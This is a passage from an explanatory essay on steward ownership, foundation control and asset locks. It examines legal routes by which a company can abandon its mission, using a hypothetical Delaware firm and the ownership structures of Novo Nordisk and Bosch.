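# Steward ownership, foundation control and asset locks: can they stop a company from converting out of its mission?

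## Votes, profits and the ways out of a company's mission

Steward ownership, foundation control and asset locks are legal arrangements that tie a business to a purpose other than enriching its owners. A Danish foundation has controlled the drug maker Novo Nordisk for decades, and the family behind the clothing company Patagonia put its voting shares into a trust in 2022. Founders who do this tend to worry less about themselves than about later managers, investors who want their money back, and heirs with plans of their own.

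A mission lock is any legal arrangement meant to keep a company to its stated purpose even if its owners or managers are replaced or change their minds. An owner can sometimes abandon the purpose without openly breaking a promise, by changing the organisation that made the promise. The owner might rewrite its constitution, give it another legal form, sell it or move its assets elsewhere. Leaving a mission this way is exit by conversion, and ordinary company law offers at least seven ways to do it.

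### What a share contains

A company is a legal person, separate from the shareholders who put money into it. An ordinary share gives its holder three rights. The first is to vote, mainly to elect directors and approve large changes. The second is to receive dividends when the directors decide to pay out profit. The third is a residual claim, the right to part of whatever remains on a sale or winding up once the company has paid its debts.

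The law does not require these rights to stay together. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the Delaware Code lets a company's founding document give a special class of shares its own rights to the company's assets on dissolution. Voting rights can also differ between classes. In a case the Delaware courts decided in 2024, Fox Corporation had one class of shares with votes and another with none, except where the founding document or the statute granted them. The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, has public shares with one vote each and unlisted shares with ten. Its co-founder Jeff Green owned nearly all of the ten-vote shares and so had about 49% of the votes, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2024). Lawyers call these dual-class shares. They usually keep a founder in charge, but the same technique can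 give the votes to someone who has no right to the profits.

A company's constitution is its founding document, called the charter or certificate of incorporation in the United States and the articles of association in Britain. It can be amended, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text on Delaware's General Corporation Law, says it is not a "forever" contract. Under that law, the board of directors, which runs the company or appoints the people who do, must propose an amendment, and the holders of more than half of the outstanding shares must approve it. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, shareholders can remove a clause that requires a special majority, such as two-thirds, only by that same higher vote.

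A company's shareholders can include foundations, trusts and nonprofits. A foundation is a legal person with assets and a purpose but no owners, and its board makes the decisions. In a trust, trustees hold property for somebody else's benefit or, in a purpose trust, for a stated purpose with no individual beneficiary. A nonprofit may earn as much as it can but may not distribute the earnings to the people who control it. *Steward Ownership* (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025) takes this definition from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann.

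Companies controlled by such bodies lack the scrutiny that shareholders provide in an ordinary company, where they elect directors, submit proposals and inspect the books. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, ask why brewers, furniture makers and newspapers under nonprofit control do well without it. They argue that a shared purpose can partly replace this scrutiny by giving managers direction and motivating staff, though they admit that such success is hard to quantify. Their theory also mainly concerns how well managers run the business, rather than whether a later board will convert it.

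Under the Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021), a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that PBC directors who sell the company need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of that benefit, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports. But the form alone barely protects the mission, because the duty lasts only as long as the company remains a PBC. Owners can turn a benefit corporation back into an ordinary one at any time, as Oxford Law Blogs (2024) pointed out.

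### The two principles of steward ownership

Under steward ownership, people or bodies committed to a company's purpose keep control of it and cannot sell that control for private gain, and profits mainly serve the purpose. The Purpose Foundation coined the name, which its booklet *Steward-Ownership* dates to 2015, but the practice is much older. The foundation is a nonprofit and the idea's chief promoter, and its sister firms invest in and advise such companies. Cools and Bueken (2025), in *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes*, credit the foundation with first developing the two principles that most writers now use.

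One principle is self-determination. Control, or the "steering wheel" as the Purpose Foundation puts it, stays with people connected to the company and its mission and is not traded on a market. In the version that Sanders and Neitzel defend, stewards choose their successors for ability and shared values, and nobody can buy or inherit the position. The other principle is that profits are a means to an end. The company can reinvest them, use them to pay for capital or give them to charity, but the stewards cannot take them out. The rule behind this is an asset lock, which bars an organisation from passing its assets or surplus to private owners, even when it is up for sale, converting or winding up. Sanders and Neitzel concede that the name is a little misleading, because a company with an asset lock can still sell its buildings and machines, so long as the proceeds do not go to those in control.

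The pure model separates votes from profits, so that stewards have only the votes and investors only the profits. Advocates disagree about how strict this separation must be. A 2024 draft of a German law for such companies, written by a group that Anne Sanders chaired, denies a share of profits even to hired managing directors. Draft principles for a Dutch law, from January 2025, would apparently let a managing director hold profit-bearing shares, and Danish foundations already allow this for executives of the companies they control. Sanders and Neitzel think the looser versions are risky. They also warn that investors without votes may still have considerable influence in practice.

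### Seven ways out

Bellbird, a hypothetical small Delaware company, makes cheap hearing aids. Its charter commits it to prices that people on low incomes can afford, and changing that commitment takes two-thirds of all votes. It has issued 1,000 shares with one vote each. The founder gave 400 to a foundation, and staff and investors own the other 600. Those 600 shares fall short of two-thirds, so the foundation is the lock-holder, the body that must consent before anyone can undo the lock. The board and all the other shareholders now want to drop the commitment and sell expensive models.

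They can try to amend the constitution, and Delaware law expressly allows a company to change its purposes. But the clause requires 667 votes, the 600 votes fall short, and the foundation refuses, so the lock works so far.

Bellbird could also change its legal form. The Trade Desk's board proposed a similar step in 2024, converting the company from a Delaware corporation into a Nevada one. The charter required 66⅔% of the votes to amend or repeal certain articles, and the new Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of them. A shareholder sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that an ordinary majority was enough, because conversion and charter amendment fall under different sections of the statute and the clause covered only amendment. The court relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance, by which a step that is lawful under one section does not become invalid because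 it has a result that another section would have barred. Until 2022 a conversion needed the consent of every share, voting or not, so earlier drafters had no reason to guard against it. For companies older than that change, any charter restriction on mergers now applies to conversions as well. The dispute did not involve a social mission, but Bellbird's clause doesn't cover conversion either, so 600 votes out of 1,000 would be enough to convert the company.

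A merger can achieve the same result. Bellbird's board sets up an empty company whose charter contains nothing about affordability and merges Bellbird into it, which under the Delaware Code again takes a majority of the outstanding shares. Whether a special-majority clause prevents this depends on its wording, as the precedents reviewed in the Trade Desk opinion show. In a 1989 dispute, a clause that gave preferred shareholders a vote on charter changes gave them no vote on a merger with the same effect. In a 1992 dispute, adding "or otherwise" to the clause made no difference. In 1998, a clause that covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" secured the vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Nonprofit nonstock corporations*, a nonprofit without shares may not merge with a PBC at all.

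Bellbird could also keep its charter unchanged and sell the business. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a sale of all or substantially all assets needs the approval of the board and a majority of the outstanding shares. Bellbird would still exist and still have its commitment to affordable hearing aids, but it would hold only the money from the sale. The factory and patents would belong to a buyer who had made no such commitment. If Bellbird has pledged its assets for a loan, the lender can enforce its security and sell them without a shareholder vote, under a provision that the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces.

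Issuing new shares is slower. If the charter authorises more shares than Bellbird has issued, the board can sell 200 of them to a friendly investor. The foundation then has 400 of 1,200 votes and everybody else has 800, which is exactly two-thirds, so the amendment that failed at the start now passes. If the charter does not authorise enough shares, raising the limit takes only an ordinary majority, and in a listed company it can take only more votes cast for than against. The foundation's share of the votes can also fall without anyone planning it, through dilution. When a company issues shares to others, every shareholder who does not buy more ends up with a smaller percentage. A lock that depends on a percentage therefore weakens with each round of fundraising.

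The shareholders might also dissolve the company and distribute what is left. The Delaware Code's *Dissolution generally; procedure* (2021) requires a board resolution and a shareholder vote. Bellbird would then pay its debts, the foundation would receive 40% of the remainder, and the other shareholders would receive 60% and could bid for the patents. Germany's justice and finance ministries want a new legal form with an asset lock that would apply on dissolution, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV, roughly "company with locked assets"). Their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) would send any surplus to another GmgV or to the state after creditors and departing members had received what they were owed.

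All of this assumes that the foundation keeps refusing. The seventh way out is to replace, persuade or buy out the lock-holder. An investor might offer the foundation enough for its 400 shares to fund hearing clinics for thirty years, and its directors might sincerely decide that the money would do more good than the votes. OpenAI's restructuring went through with the agreement of its nonprofit parent. Sanders and Neitzel worry about a quieter kind of replacement, in which a managing director fills the council of stewards with friends. Germany's justice and finance ministries propose making membership of a GmgV non-transferable, which would stop investors from buying control but not from persuading the lock-holder.

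### Four questions for any lock

Bellbird's founder could have closed several of these routes with better drafting. A clause requiring the foundation's consent to any amendment, conversion, merger, sale or dissolution would have stopped the 600 votes each time. It would also have survived dilution, because it would not depend on a percentage. It would not have protected the mission if the foundation changed its mind. Each device leaves its own gaps, so the same four questions apply to all of them: who holds the lock, which of the seven routes it covers, who can change it, and who can go to court or to a regulator if the company ignores it.

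Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty of a PBC's directors to balance interests. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If Bellbird were a PBC, a customer who could no longer afford its hearing aids would have no claim under that duty. Foundations have a different weakness, which European lawyers call the control gap. No owner stands to lose money when the board misbehaves, so there may be nobody with a reason to complain. Sanders and Neitzel describe how different countries fill this gap. Denmark has a supervisory authority that must approve changes to a foundation's charter. In the Netherlands, a public prosecutor or an interested party can ask a court to remove a board member. Germany also has supervisory authorities,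 but they often seem to lack the staff and business knowledge for the job.

### The objection of rigidity

A lock strong enough to stop a company from abandoning its mission can also block a change the company needs. Suppose ordinary earphones could do what Bellbird's hearing aids do, and only a merger with a larger manufacturer would save the firm. A foundation that vetoed every merger would preserve Bellbird's charter but let the company go bankrupt.

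Critics have made this objection most sharply against the planned GmgV. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a German free-market think tank, predicts "dead capital", bureaucracy and ossification. The German bar association, the Deutscher Anwaltverein, lists more specific concerns in its parliamentary lobbying register entry, *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026): harder financing, poor allocation of capital, obstacles to a firm reaching its best owner, and the dangers of an "eternity guarantee".

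Defenders reply that most locks permit change if someone outside the company consents. Under the Dutch principles, a steward-owned company could convert into another form if a court approved and its accumulated wealth stayed protected. Sanders and Neitzel insist that even under their stricter German draft, any generation of stewards may redirect, sell or close the business, provided they do not keep the proceeds for themselves. That seems a fair answer to the charge of dead capital, since the company can invest the money wherever it likes. Outside consent is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because whoever can approve a change that rescues the company can also approve one that betrays its mission, and will have to tell them apart largely from what the company's own managers choose to disclose.

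The German plans also go further than the reply allows for. Sanders and her colleagues considered allowing conversion with court approval but rejected it because they thought it would be too difficult, costly and slow for a court to work out which assets the company had accumulated under the lock. The federal justice and finance ministries would also rule out conversion into any other German legal form. They would forbid profit-linked loans and similar finance that the 2024 draft had permitted, which strengthens the bar association's point about financing. None of this is law yet; in July 2026 a motion in the Bundestag was still urging the government to present a bill. The ministries are also considering whether founders should be able to add further unalterable clauses, for instance on the firm's line of business or whether it may ever be sold. If Bellbird's founder had written a ban on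 sales into such a clause, neither the stewards nor a court could have lifted it when the earphones arrived.

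## A foundation with most of the votes: Novo Nordisk

Bellbird's foundation had 40% of the votes, enough to block a two-thirds resolution until the company issued more shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. It can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The company's purpose therefore depends on the ten people on the foundation's board and on the rules that limit what they may agree to.

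The company decided in September 2026 to shorten its name to Novo, as Realtid's *Novo Nordisk byter namn och ändrar loggan* (2026) reported. The foundation's 2024 charter uses the longer name.

### From the foundation to the boardroom

The structure took most of a century to build. A timeline by the accounting firm PwC starts in 1924–25, when the insulin maker Nordisk started under a foundation. Novo, then a separate company, came under its own foundation in 1951. The two foundations merged in 1989, as did the two companies. In 1999–2000 the group split off its enzyme business, Novozymes, and created a holding company, Novo Holdings, between the foundation and the businesses.

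An enterprise foundation, meaning one that controls a business, sits at the top of Novo Nordisk's ownership structure. Employees elect three of the foundation's ten board members. The other seven hold their seats under its charter, and when one of those seats becomes vacant, the remaining charter-elected members choose the successor. The foundation's board also chooses the board of Novo Holdings, which the foundation wholly owns.

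Novo Holdings manages the foundation's wealth and casts its votes in two listed companies, Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. Novonesis sells enzymes and microbes and was formed by the merger of Novozymes and Chr. Hansen in 2024. Novo Nordisk's shareholders elect its chair, vice chair and other directors every year by a simple majority, and its staff in Denmark elect four more. The directors then appoint the executives. So a majority on the foundation's board can, through two sets of votes, determine who runs Novo Nordisk.

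The foundation's board normally holds back from using this power. Novo Holdings nominates only two directors to each company, and the foundation's principles call for an independent chair at both. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gets votes and profits through the same shares, unlike Bosch, the German engineering group, which puts them in different bodies.

### How 28% of the shares gives 77% of the votes

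Novo Holdings owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares, which do not trade. The B shares trade in Copenhagen and, through depositary receipts, in New York. The number of votes a share carries depends on its face value, a fixed accounting amount unrelated to its market price. According to Novo Nordisk, every DKK 0.01 of face value carries ten votes in an A share and one in a B share, and the company's total share capital is DKK 446.5 million. Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* reports that Novo Holdings also owned B shares with a face value of about DKK 17.8 million in November 2024.

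| Class | Total capital (DKK) | Total votes | Novo Holdings' capital (DKK) | Novo Holdings' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shares | 107,487,200 | 107.5 billion | 107,487,200 | 107.5 billion |
| B shares | 339,012,800 | 33.9 billion | 17,756,050 | 1.8 billion |
| Both | 446,500,000 | 141.4 billion | 125,243,250 | 109.3 billion |

The foundation has 109.3 billion of the 141.4 billion votes (77.3%) and DKK 125.2 million of the DKK 446.5 million in share capital (28.05%). Novo Holdings publishes the same percentages for the end of 2025. The A shares alone supply 76 of the 77 percentage points of votes, so the foundation could sell all its B shares and lose almost no control. Its voting share at a meeting is slightly higher than 77.3%, because the total includes shares that the company has bought back and cannot vote.

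Buybacks have the opposite effect to dilution. When the company cancels B shares but no A shares, the foundation's percentage of the votes rises even if it buys none itself. In the articles Novo Nordisk (2024) adopted that March, the B capital was DKK 4.5 million larger than it is now and the A capital was the same. Novo Holdings' present holding would have given it 77.0% of the votes at that time.

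The A shares' extra votes bring no extra dividends, because the company's articles bar A shareholders from receiving a higher percentage dividend than B shareholders. The total dividend for 2025 was DKK 11.70 per share in both classes (Novo Nordisk, 2026), or about DKK 14.7 billion for Novo Holdings and about DKK 37 billion for all other shareholders. Novo Nordisk therefore follows steward ownership's principle on control much more closely than its principle on profits, since most of what it pays out goes to ordinary investors, who may use it as they like.

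The foundation's 77% of the votes is also not enough to amend Novo Nordisk's articles. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. The foundation meets the first requirement alone but falls far short of the second. If every share were represented, it would need the owners of nearly 54% of the remaining capital to vote with it. The foundation can therefore veto an amendment. The other investors can too if enough of them vote the same way, but they cannot veto the election of directors.

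### What the foundation's board may not do

Novo Nordisk's own articles let Novo Holdings sell its A shares if it first offers them to the other A shareholders, and there are currently none. The ban on a sale is in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, whose current version its board adopted in September 2024. Under Article 4, the foundation may not part with its shares in Novo Holdings for as long as it exists. Its board must also use its power over Novo Holdings "to hinder any divestment" of A shares in Novo Nordisk or Novonesis. The board must block any capital increase in Novo Holdings that would end the foundation's majority there, because a buyer might otherwise try to get control of the A shares by buying into the company that owns them.

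Article 3 concerns the companies' objects, the part of a company's constitution that describes its business. If somebody proposes to limit them, the foundation must vote against the proposal unless two-thirds of its own board has adopted it and the Danish authorities have approved it. An investor therefore cannot get such a change through just by winning over the foundation's representatives at a shareholders' meeting. The rule is aimed at conversion out of the mission.

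But the duty covers only proposals that limit the objects, so the foundation would be free to support one that added a new line of business. The objects are also broad. They are to research, make and sell pharmaceutical, medical and technical products and services, plus any related activity the directors choose, while striving to act in a "financially, environmentally, and socially responsible way". They do not mention diabetes or what patients can afford. Novo Nordisk could therefore double the price of insulin without changing its constitution, whereas Bellbird's shareholders had to remove a clause before they could raise prices.

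Article 4 also has an exception that lets the foundation give up control of either company in a capital increase or merger, if its board considers this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. The foundation must then strive to keep "material influence". The board therefore can't sell control for cash, but it can give up control in return for a larger or better-funded company. Giving up control now requires two-thirds of the board and the consent of the foundation authority. A superseded 2020 version of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* had the same exception without either condition, so the lock has become tighter. Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*, a public description of the structure, omits the exception and describes the foundation as obliged to maintain its controlling ownership.

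The charter protects some of these rules better than others. The board must be unanimous to change the foundation's objects or dissolve the foundation, but any other amendment takes two-thirds. The objects are in Article 2 and the ban on selling A shares is in Article 4, so under the charter alone, seven of the ten board members could vote to delete the ban. Novo Nordisk tells investors that the difference in votes between its two share classes "cannot be revoked", because revoking it would violate the foundation's articles. That is true of the current articles, but the foundation's board can change them with official approval.

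The seven members would still have to explain how a sale fitted the foundation's first object, "to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and its sister companies. Changing that object does require unanimity. It is probably the strongest protection in the charter, but it is vague, because a board might sincerely believe that a richer owner would provide a more stable basis.

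### Supervising a foundation that has no owners

The foundation has no owners who could vote its board out. The charter-elected members choose their own successors by a two-thirds majority. Public authorities and outside donors take no part in the election, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* for 2025. The chair answers to the rest of the board, which elects him each year. He also leads the committee that nominates board members, but leaves the room when it discusses his own position.

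Danish law fills the gap with a regulator, the Danish Business Authority. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ* on governance, the authority is responsible for ensuring that boards manage enterprise foundations responsibly and in line with the law and their own articles. It can have the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board convened. It must also approve changes to a foundation's charter, so the seven members who wanted to delete the ban on selling A shares would have to persuade the authority as well as each other.

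That is a real check, and Bellbird's foundation had nothing like it. But a regulator that enforces the law and the charter can't easily object when a board does something lawful but unwise. The foundation's board alone seems to decide questions such as who should chair a drug company.

Enterprise foundations must also report every year on how far they follow a national set of recommendations, and explain any departure. Under the recommendations, at least a third of a foundation's board members should be independent, not counting employee representatives. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four independent members out of seven. It elects its charter members for one year at a time instead of the recommended two to four, which it says makes it easier to coordinate succession across the group's boards.

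If the foundation dissolved, its assets could go only to the aims in its charter: a stable basis for the companies, medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. This asset lock covers only what the foundation owns. Novo Nordisk's factories and patents belong to the company, and more than 70% of the residual claim on them belongs to investors who are not bound by the foundation's charter.

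### The board overhaul of 2025

In 2025 the foundation's board and the company's board disagreed about who should run the company. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that it would call an extraordinary general meeting because talks with the foundation had not produced "a common understanding". The company's directors had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration".

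The foundation proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, as chair of the company's board. In a statement carried by PR Newswire, the foundation said it expected him to stay for two to three years. He would help the new management carry out its plans and restore the company's growth, and find a successor who could lead the company into the 2030s.

The meeting took place on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported the same day that the chair, Helge Lund, had stepped down along with the vice chair, Henrik Poulsen, and five other directors. Only one director whom the shareholders had elected earlier remained. Sørensen became chair, and three other new directors joined him. Mikael Dolsten, who had also been a candidate, was no longer standing by the time of the vote, and the foundation left further nominations to the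 new board.

Opposition from investors could not have changed the result. Shareholders other than Novo Holdings together owned 72% of the capital but had less than 23% of the votes. They had several grounds for complaint. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors now counted as independent, as Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* acknowledges in the annual report for 2025. The same man chaired the company and the foundation that controls it, so the largest owner's chief representative was supervising himself. The foundation had suspended its stated principle that an independent chair secures an arm's-length relationship and a balance of power, and had done so during a dispute to which it was a party. The old board had just completed a questionnaire for its annual evaluation. The new chair received the results, but nobody drew conclusions from them because most of the people concerned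 had left.

The foundation answers that this was a temporary exception, made because the company needed a chair with deep experience of the firm and the industry. Sørensen gave up his seat at Novo Holdings so that he would not chair all three levels of the group, and Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board, now chairs the holding company. Novo Nordisk's shareholders added three directors at their March 2026 meeting, bringing the number of independent directors to five out of eight. Poul Weihrauch joined as an observer, and the board intends to nominate him as a director in 2027.

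This deals with the number of independent directors fairly well. It does less about the chair, since shareholders re-elected Sørensen at the same meeting and the foundation alone will decide when the exception ends. Investors who bought B shares can hardly claim not to have known about the voting structure, which the company explains on its website. But they may have relied on the principle of an independent chair, which turned out to be a policy the foundation could suspend.

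Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that the affair had confirmed her foundation's choice to take the opposite approach. She argued that if a foundation has red lines, the company it controls needs to understand them. In the same article, Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that the episode could harm international investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies. That would matter to any firm hoping to combine a lock with outside capital. Still, Niels Peter Louis-Hansen announced a plan to place his stake in the Danish company Coloplast in a new foundation. Ferslev (2026), in *Louis-Hansen satser på fondsmodellen i skyggen af Novo*, welcomed the plan as good news that carried some risk.

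The dispute was a mixed test of the lock. It showed that the foundation's votes carry real power, and any board that tried to sell Novo Nordisk against the foundation's wishes could expect to be removed within weeks. But the foundation used its votes to restore growth, a goal most outside investors presumably shared, and not in response to a threat to the company's purpose. A different foundation board could have used the same votes to install a chair with the opposite plan, and the charter would have allowed that too. Foundation control of this kind determines who makes the decisions but leaves them mostly free to choose, within objects broad enough to cover almost anything a drug company might do.

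### The seven routes

At Bellbird, 60% of the shareholders wanted to leave the mission and looked for a procedure that would let them. Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders have no such procedure, because they hold less than 23% of the votes and cannot reach the majority that any step would require. A conversion is harder to prevent if the foundation's own board is tempted to leave the mission.

Amending the company's constitution would then take the foundation's votes and those of many other investors. If the amendment limited the company's objects, the authorities and seven members of the foundation's board would have to approve it first. The foundation can decide for itself whether to support any other amendment.

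The foundation's charter offers weaker protection against a change in the company's legal form or a move to another country, because it has no clause about either. If Novo Nordisk proposed to become a Dutch company with the same objects and the same two classes of shares, Article 3 would not oblige the foundation to oppose the change. The foundation could still refuse, and its general duty to provide a stable basis might be a reason to. The Trade Desk's shareholders discovered a similar gap in their own company's charter.

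A merger is the route the charter explicitly leaves open, if two-thirds of the board approve and the authority consents. A merger can also reduce the foundation's control without ending it. Novo Holdings still describes itself as having more than 70% of the votes in both Novo Nordisk and Novonesis, but its figure for Novonesis at the end of 2025 was 63.4%. Novonesis was formed by a merger, and issuing new B shares to pay for a merger would lower the percentage in this way.

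Selling the business itself is harder to assess. If Novo Nordisk sold its insulin and obesity drugs to an American competitor and kept the money, no A shares would change hands and the objects would stay the same. Neither the company's articles nor the foundation's charter has a specific rule for such a sale. The main protection is the foundation's power to replace the directors. Shareholders with 5% of the capital can demand an extraordinary meeting, but the company has two weeks to call it and must then give three to five weeks' notice. The directors could sign a contract in the meantime, although a sale of that size would normally need competition approval, which takes far longer. If the foundation's own board favoured the sale, the only remaining obstacle would be the "stable basis" wording, and only if a regulator were willing to enforce it.

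Issuing new shares poses little danger to the foundation's majority for now. The directors have authority until April 2028 to raise the share capital by up to DKK 44.65 million, a tenth of the present total. Even if they issued only B shares and the foundation bought none, it would still have about 75% of the votes. Novo Nordisk could more than double its capital in this way before the foundation lost its majority. The charter directs the foundation's board to set money aside to take part in future share issues, and Novo Holdings had investments worth DKK 238 billion outside the two companies at the end of 2025.

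Dissolving Novo Nordisk requires the same double two-thirds majority as amending its articles. In a dissolution, B shareholders would first get back the face value of their shares, then A shareholders would get back theirs, and all shareholders would divide the rest in proportion to their holdings. About 28% would go to Novo Holdings and stay under the foundation's asset lock, while the other 72% would go to other shareholders, permanently outside the lock.

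The last route is to replace or persuade the lock-holder. It is almost impossible for outsiders to replace the foundation's board, because its seats are not for sale and no outsider can fill the charter-elected ones. But every charter-elected seat comes up for election each spring, so a determined group of insiders with two-thirds of the votes could remake the board within a year or so.

Persuasion may be the more serious risk, as it was at Bellbird, because three of the foundation's four objects concern research and good causes that a bidder's money could pay for. To accept an offer, the members would have to amend Article 4 and convince the Danish Business Authority, and a single dissenting member could stop them from rewriting the first object to make the sale easier to defend. Otherwise, the decision would depend on how they interpret a dead founder's intentions. The board chair of one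 large Danish foundation once told Ferslev that making decisions was like having long conversations with a person who had died.

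## Votes in one body, profits in another: Bosch and Patagonia

With official approval, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board could sell its company and choose which good causes to fund with the proceeds. Bosch and Patagonia separate those two powers. At each company, one body has most or all of the votes but very little claim to the profits, so it would gain almost nothing from a sale. Another body owns nearly all the capital but has no votes, so it cannot order a sale even if it could use the money.

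Bellbird's founder could have done the same by giving all the votes to a trust and all rights to profits to a charity that runs hearing clinics. An investor's offer to pay for thirty years of clinics would please the charity, but only the trust could accept it, and the trust would receive none of the money. The investor would have to persuade both, which is difficult only if the two are run by different people with different reasons for refusing.

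### Bosch: 94% of the capital and no vote

Bosch, which supplies car makers and also sells power tools and household appliances, had sales of €91 billion in 2025 and about 413,000 employees. Its parent company, Robert Bosch GmbH, is a German private limited company. Bosch (2026) publishes the main percentages. The figures for the two smallest stakes come from Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) and Kögel and Berg's *Die Unternehmensverfassung des Hauses Bosch als Grundmodell der Doppelstiftung* (2011).

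| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung GmbH, a charity | 94% | none |
| ERBO II GmbH, a non-profit founded by the family | 5% | none |
| Robert Bosch GmbH itself | 1% | none |
| Bosch family | about 0.001% | 7% |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG | about 0.01% | 93% |

The company's articles assign votes without regard to capital. The Industrietreuhand's stake has a face value of €120,000, and the charity's is more than nine thousand times as large.

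Although *Stiftung* means foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung is a limited company with charitable purposes. The Industrietreuhand, or "industrial trust", is a limited partnership. According to Kögel and Berg, Robert Bosch avoided creating a foundation because he did not want to entrust his company's safety to the state or place his life's work under the authorities that supervise foundations. Denmark relies on that kind of authority to oversee Novo Nordisk's foundation.

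### What the founder asked for

Robert Bosch started the business in 1886. In 1937 he turned it from a stock corporation into a GmbH to prevent outside influence, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung, and a year later he wrote his will. *Robert Bosch*, a special issue of the company's history magazine, Magazin zur Bosch-Geschichte, quotes his wish that the firm survive for as many generations as possible and always keep its financial independence and ability to act. He also wanted his descendants to stay connected to the firm and part of its earnings to serve the public good.

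These aims concern who controls Bosch and where some of its money goes, and place few limits on what it makes. Bosch could switch from car parts to software without violating the will, but it could not become a division of a competitor. Its mission is therefore easier to check than Novo Nordisk's "stable basis" or Patagonia's promise to save the planet, because an outsider can usually tell whether a company is still independent.

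Bosch's will left the choice of structure to seven executors, who had thirty years to make it. He died in 1942. Between 1962 and 1964, a company he had set up in 1921 to manage his assets, now the Robert Bosch Stiftung, bought most of the heirs' shares at a moderate price. It ended up with about 86% of the capital and transferred its votes to a new company, the predecessor of the Industrietreuhand.

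The separation of votes from profits that now protects Bosch from a sale began partly as a way to keep dividends tax-free. The German tax authorities then took the view that a charity with more than 25% of a company's votes was running a business, which would have made its dividends taxable. Kögel and Berg call this decisive for the design. Later, answering critics who consider such structures an abuse of tax law, they say the executors mainly wanted to separate business from philanthropy. Both motives may have been real.

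In 2020 the family gave away nearly all of the 7.4% of the capital it still owned. About 5.4 percentage points went to ERBO II and about 2 to a dependent foundation that the Robert Bosch Stiftung administers. The family kept around 7% of the votes.

### Ten partners who choose their successors

In 2011 the Industrietreuhand had ten partners. Two were personally liable for its debts, and the other eight had each contributed €6,000. When a partner leaves, the others choose a successor by majority vote. The company's history magazine describes the partners as former and serving Bosch executives, experienced outside businesspeople, and the founder's grandson Christof Bosch, who speaks for the family. Serving executives have therefore had a vote in the body that controls their own company.

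The managing partner, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, also chairs Robert Bosch GmbH's supervisory board, which oversees the executives. In 2011 the chair and four other partners sat on that board, and employees filled half its seats.

The partners change fairly often. Bosch reported that Gerd Chrzanowski, head of the retail group that owns Lidl, replaced Renate Köcher, who runs a polling institute, when her term ended in March 2025. He left after a year because the two groups' businesses increasingly overlapped. Bosch said both sides had agreed on his departure as a precaution. Alexander Birken of the retailer Otto took his place. That looks like a responsible way to handle a conflict of interest, but it depended on the people involved recognising the conflict and agreeing to act.

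The Robert Bosch Stiftung has its own small group of members, nine of them in 2011, drawn from the family, business and public life. Under its articles (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2020), a member pays €1,000 for a share, has one vote regardless of the share's size, receives no profit and gets back no more than the purchase price on leaving. Members serve renewable five-year terms and must leave when they turn 74. If a member dies, the heirs cannot exercise the share's rights and must give it up when the company asks.

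Changing the rules on transferring shares, leaving, profits or dissolution takes 85% of all members' votes, so with nine members, eight would have to agree. A clause elsewhere in the articles requires the charity to manage its Bosch shares in the founder's spirit, but changing it takes only three-quarters of the votes cast, the ordinary rule for a GmbH. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter, by contrast, gives its strongest protection to the foundation's purpose.

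The most important rules are in the articles of Robert Bosch GmbH, because they separate the votes from the capital. German law again requires three-quarters of the votes cast to amend them. The Industrietreuhand holds 93% of the votes, so it can amend the articles alone unless they set a threshold above that. The family, with 7%, could then discuss a change but not block it.

A charity without votes also cannot control its own income. Bosch keeps most of its profits in the business, and Kögel and Berg quote a legal commentary's complaint that charities in such structures receive "extremely modest income". They reply that the law sets no minimum payout, that 5% to 10% of profits is usual, and that founders should write a minimum into the operating company's articles. Berg was a managing director of the Stiftung at the time, so he had an interest in defending the model, but also in larger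 dividends. Bosch's record does show steady payments. In 2009 the group made an operating loss of €1.2 billion but released reserves to pay the charity €66.9 million, slightly more than the year before. In 2025 the charity's funding came to €195 million. The complaint about the amount is fair, but a charity that could demand higher dividends could also put pressure on the company to sell, and the executors had good reason to prevent that.

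### Patagonia's two new owners

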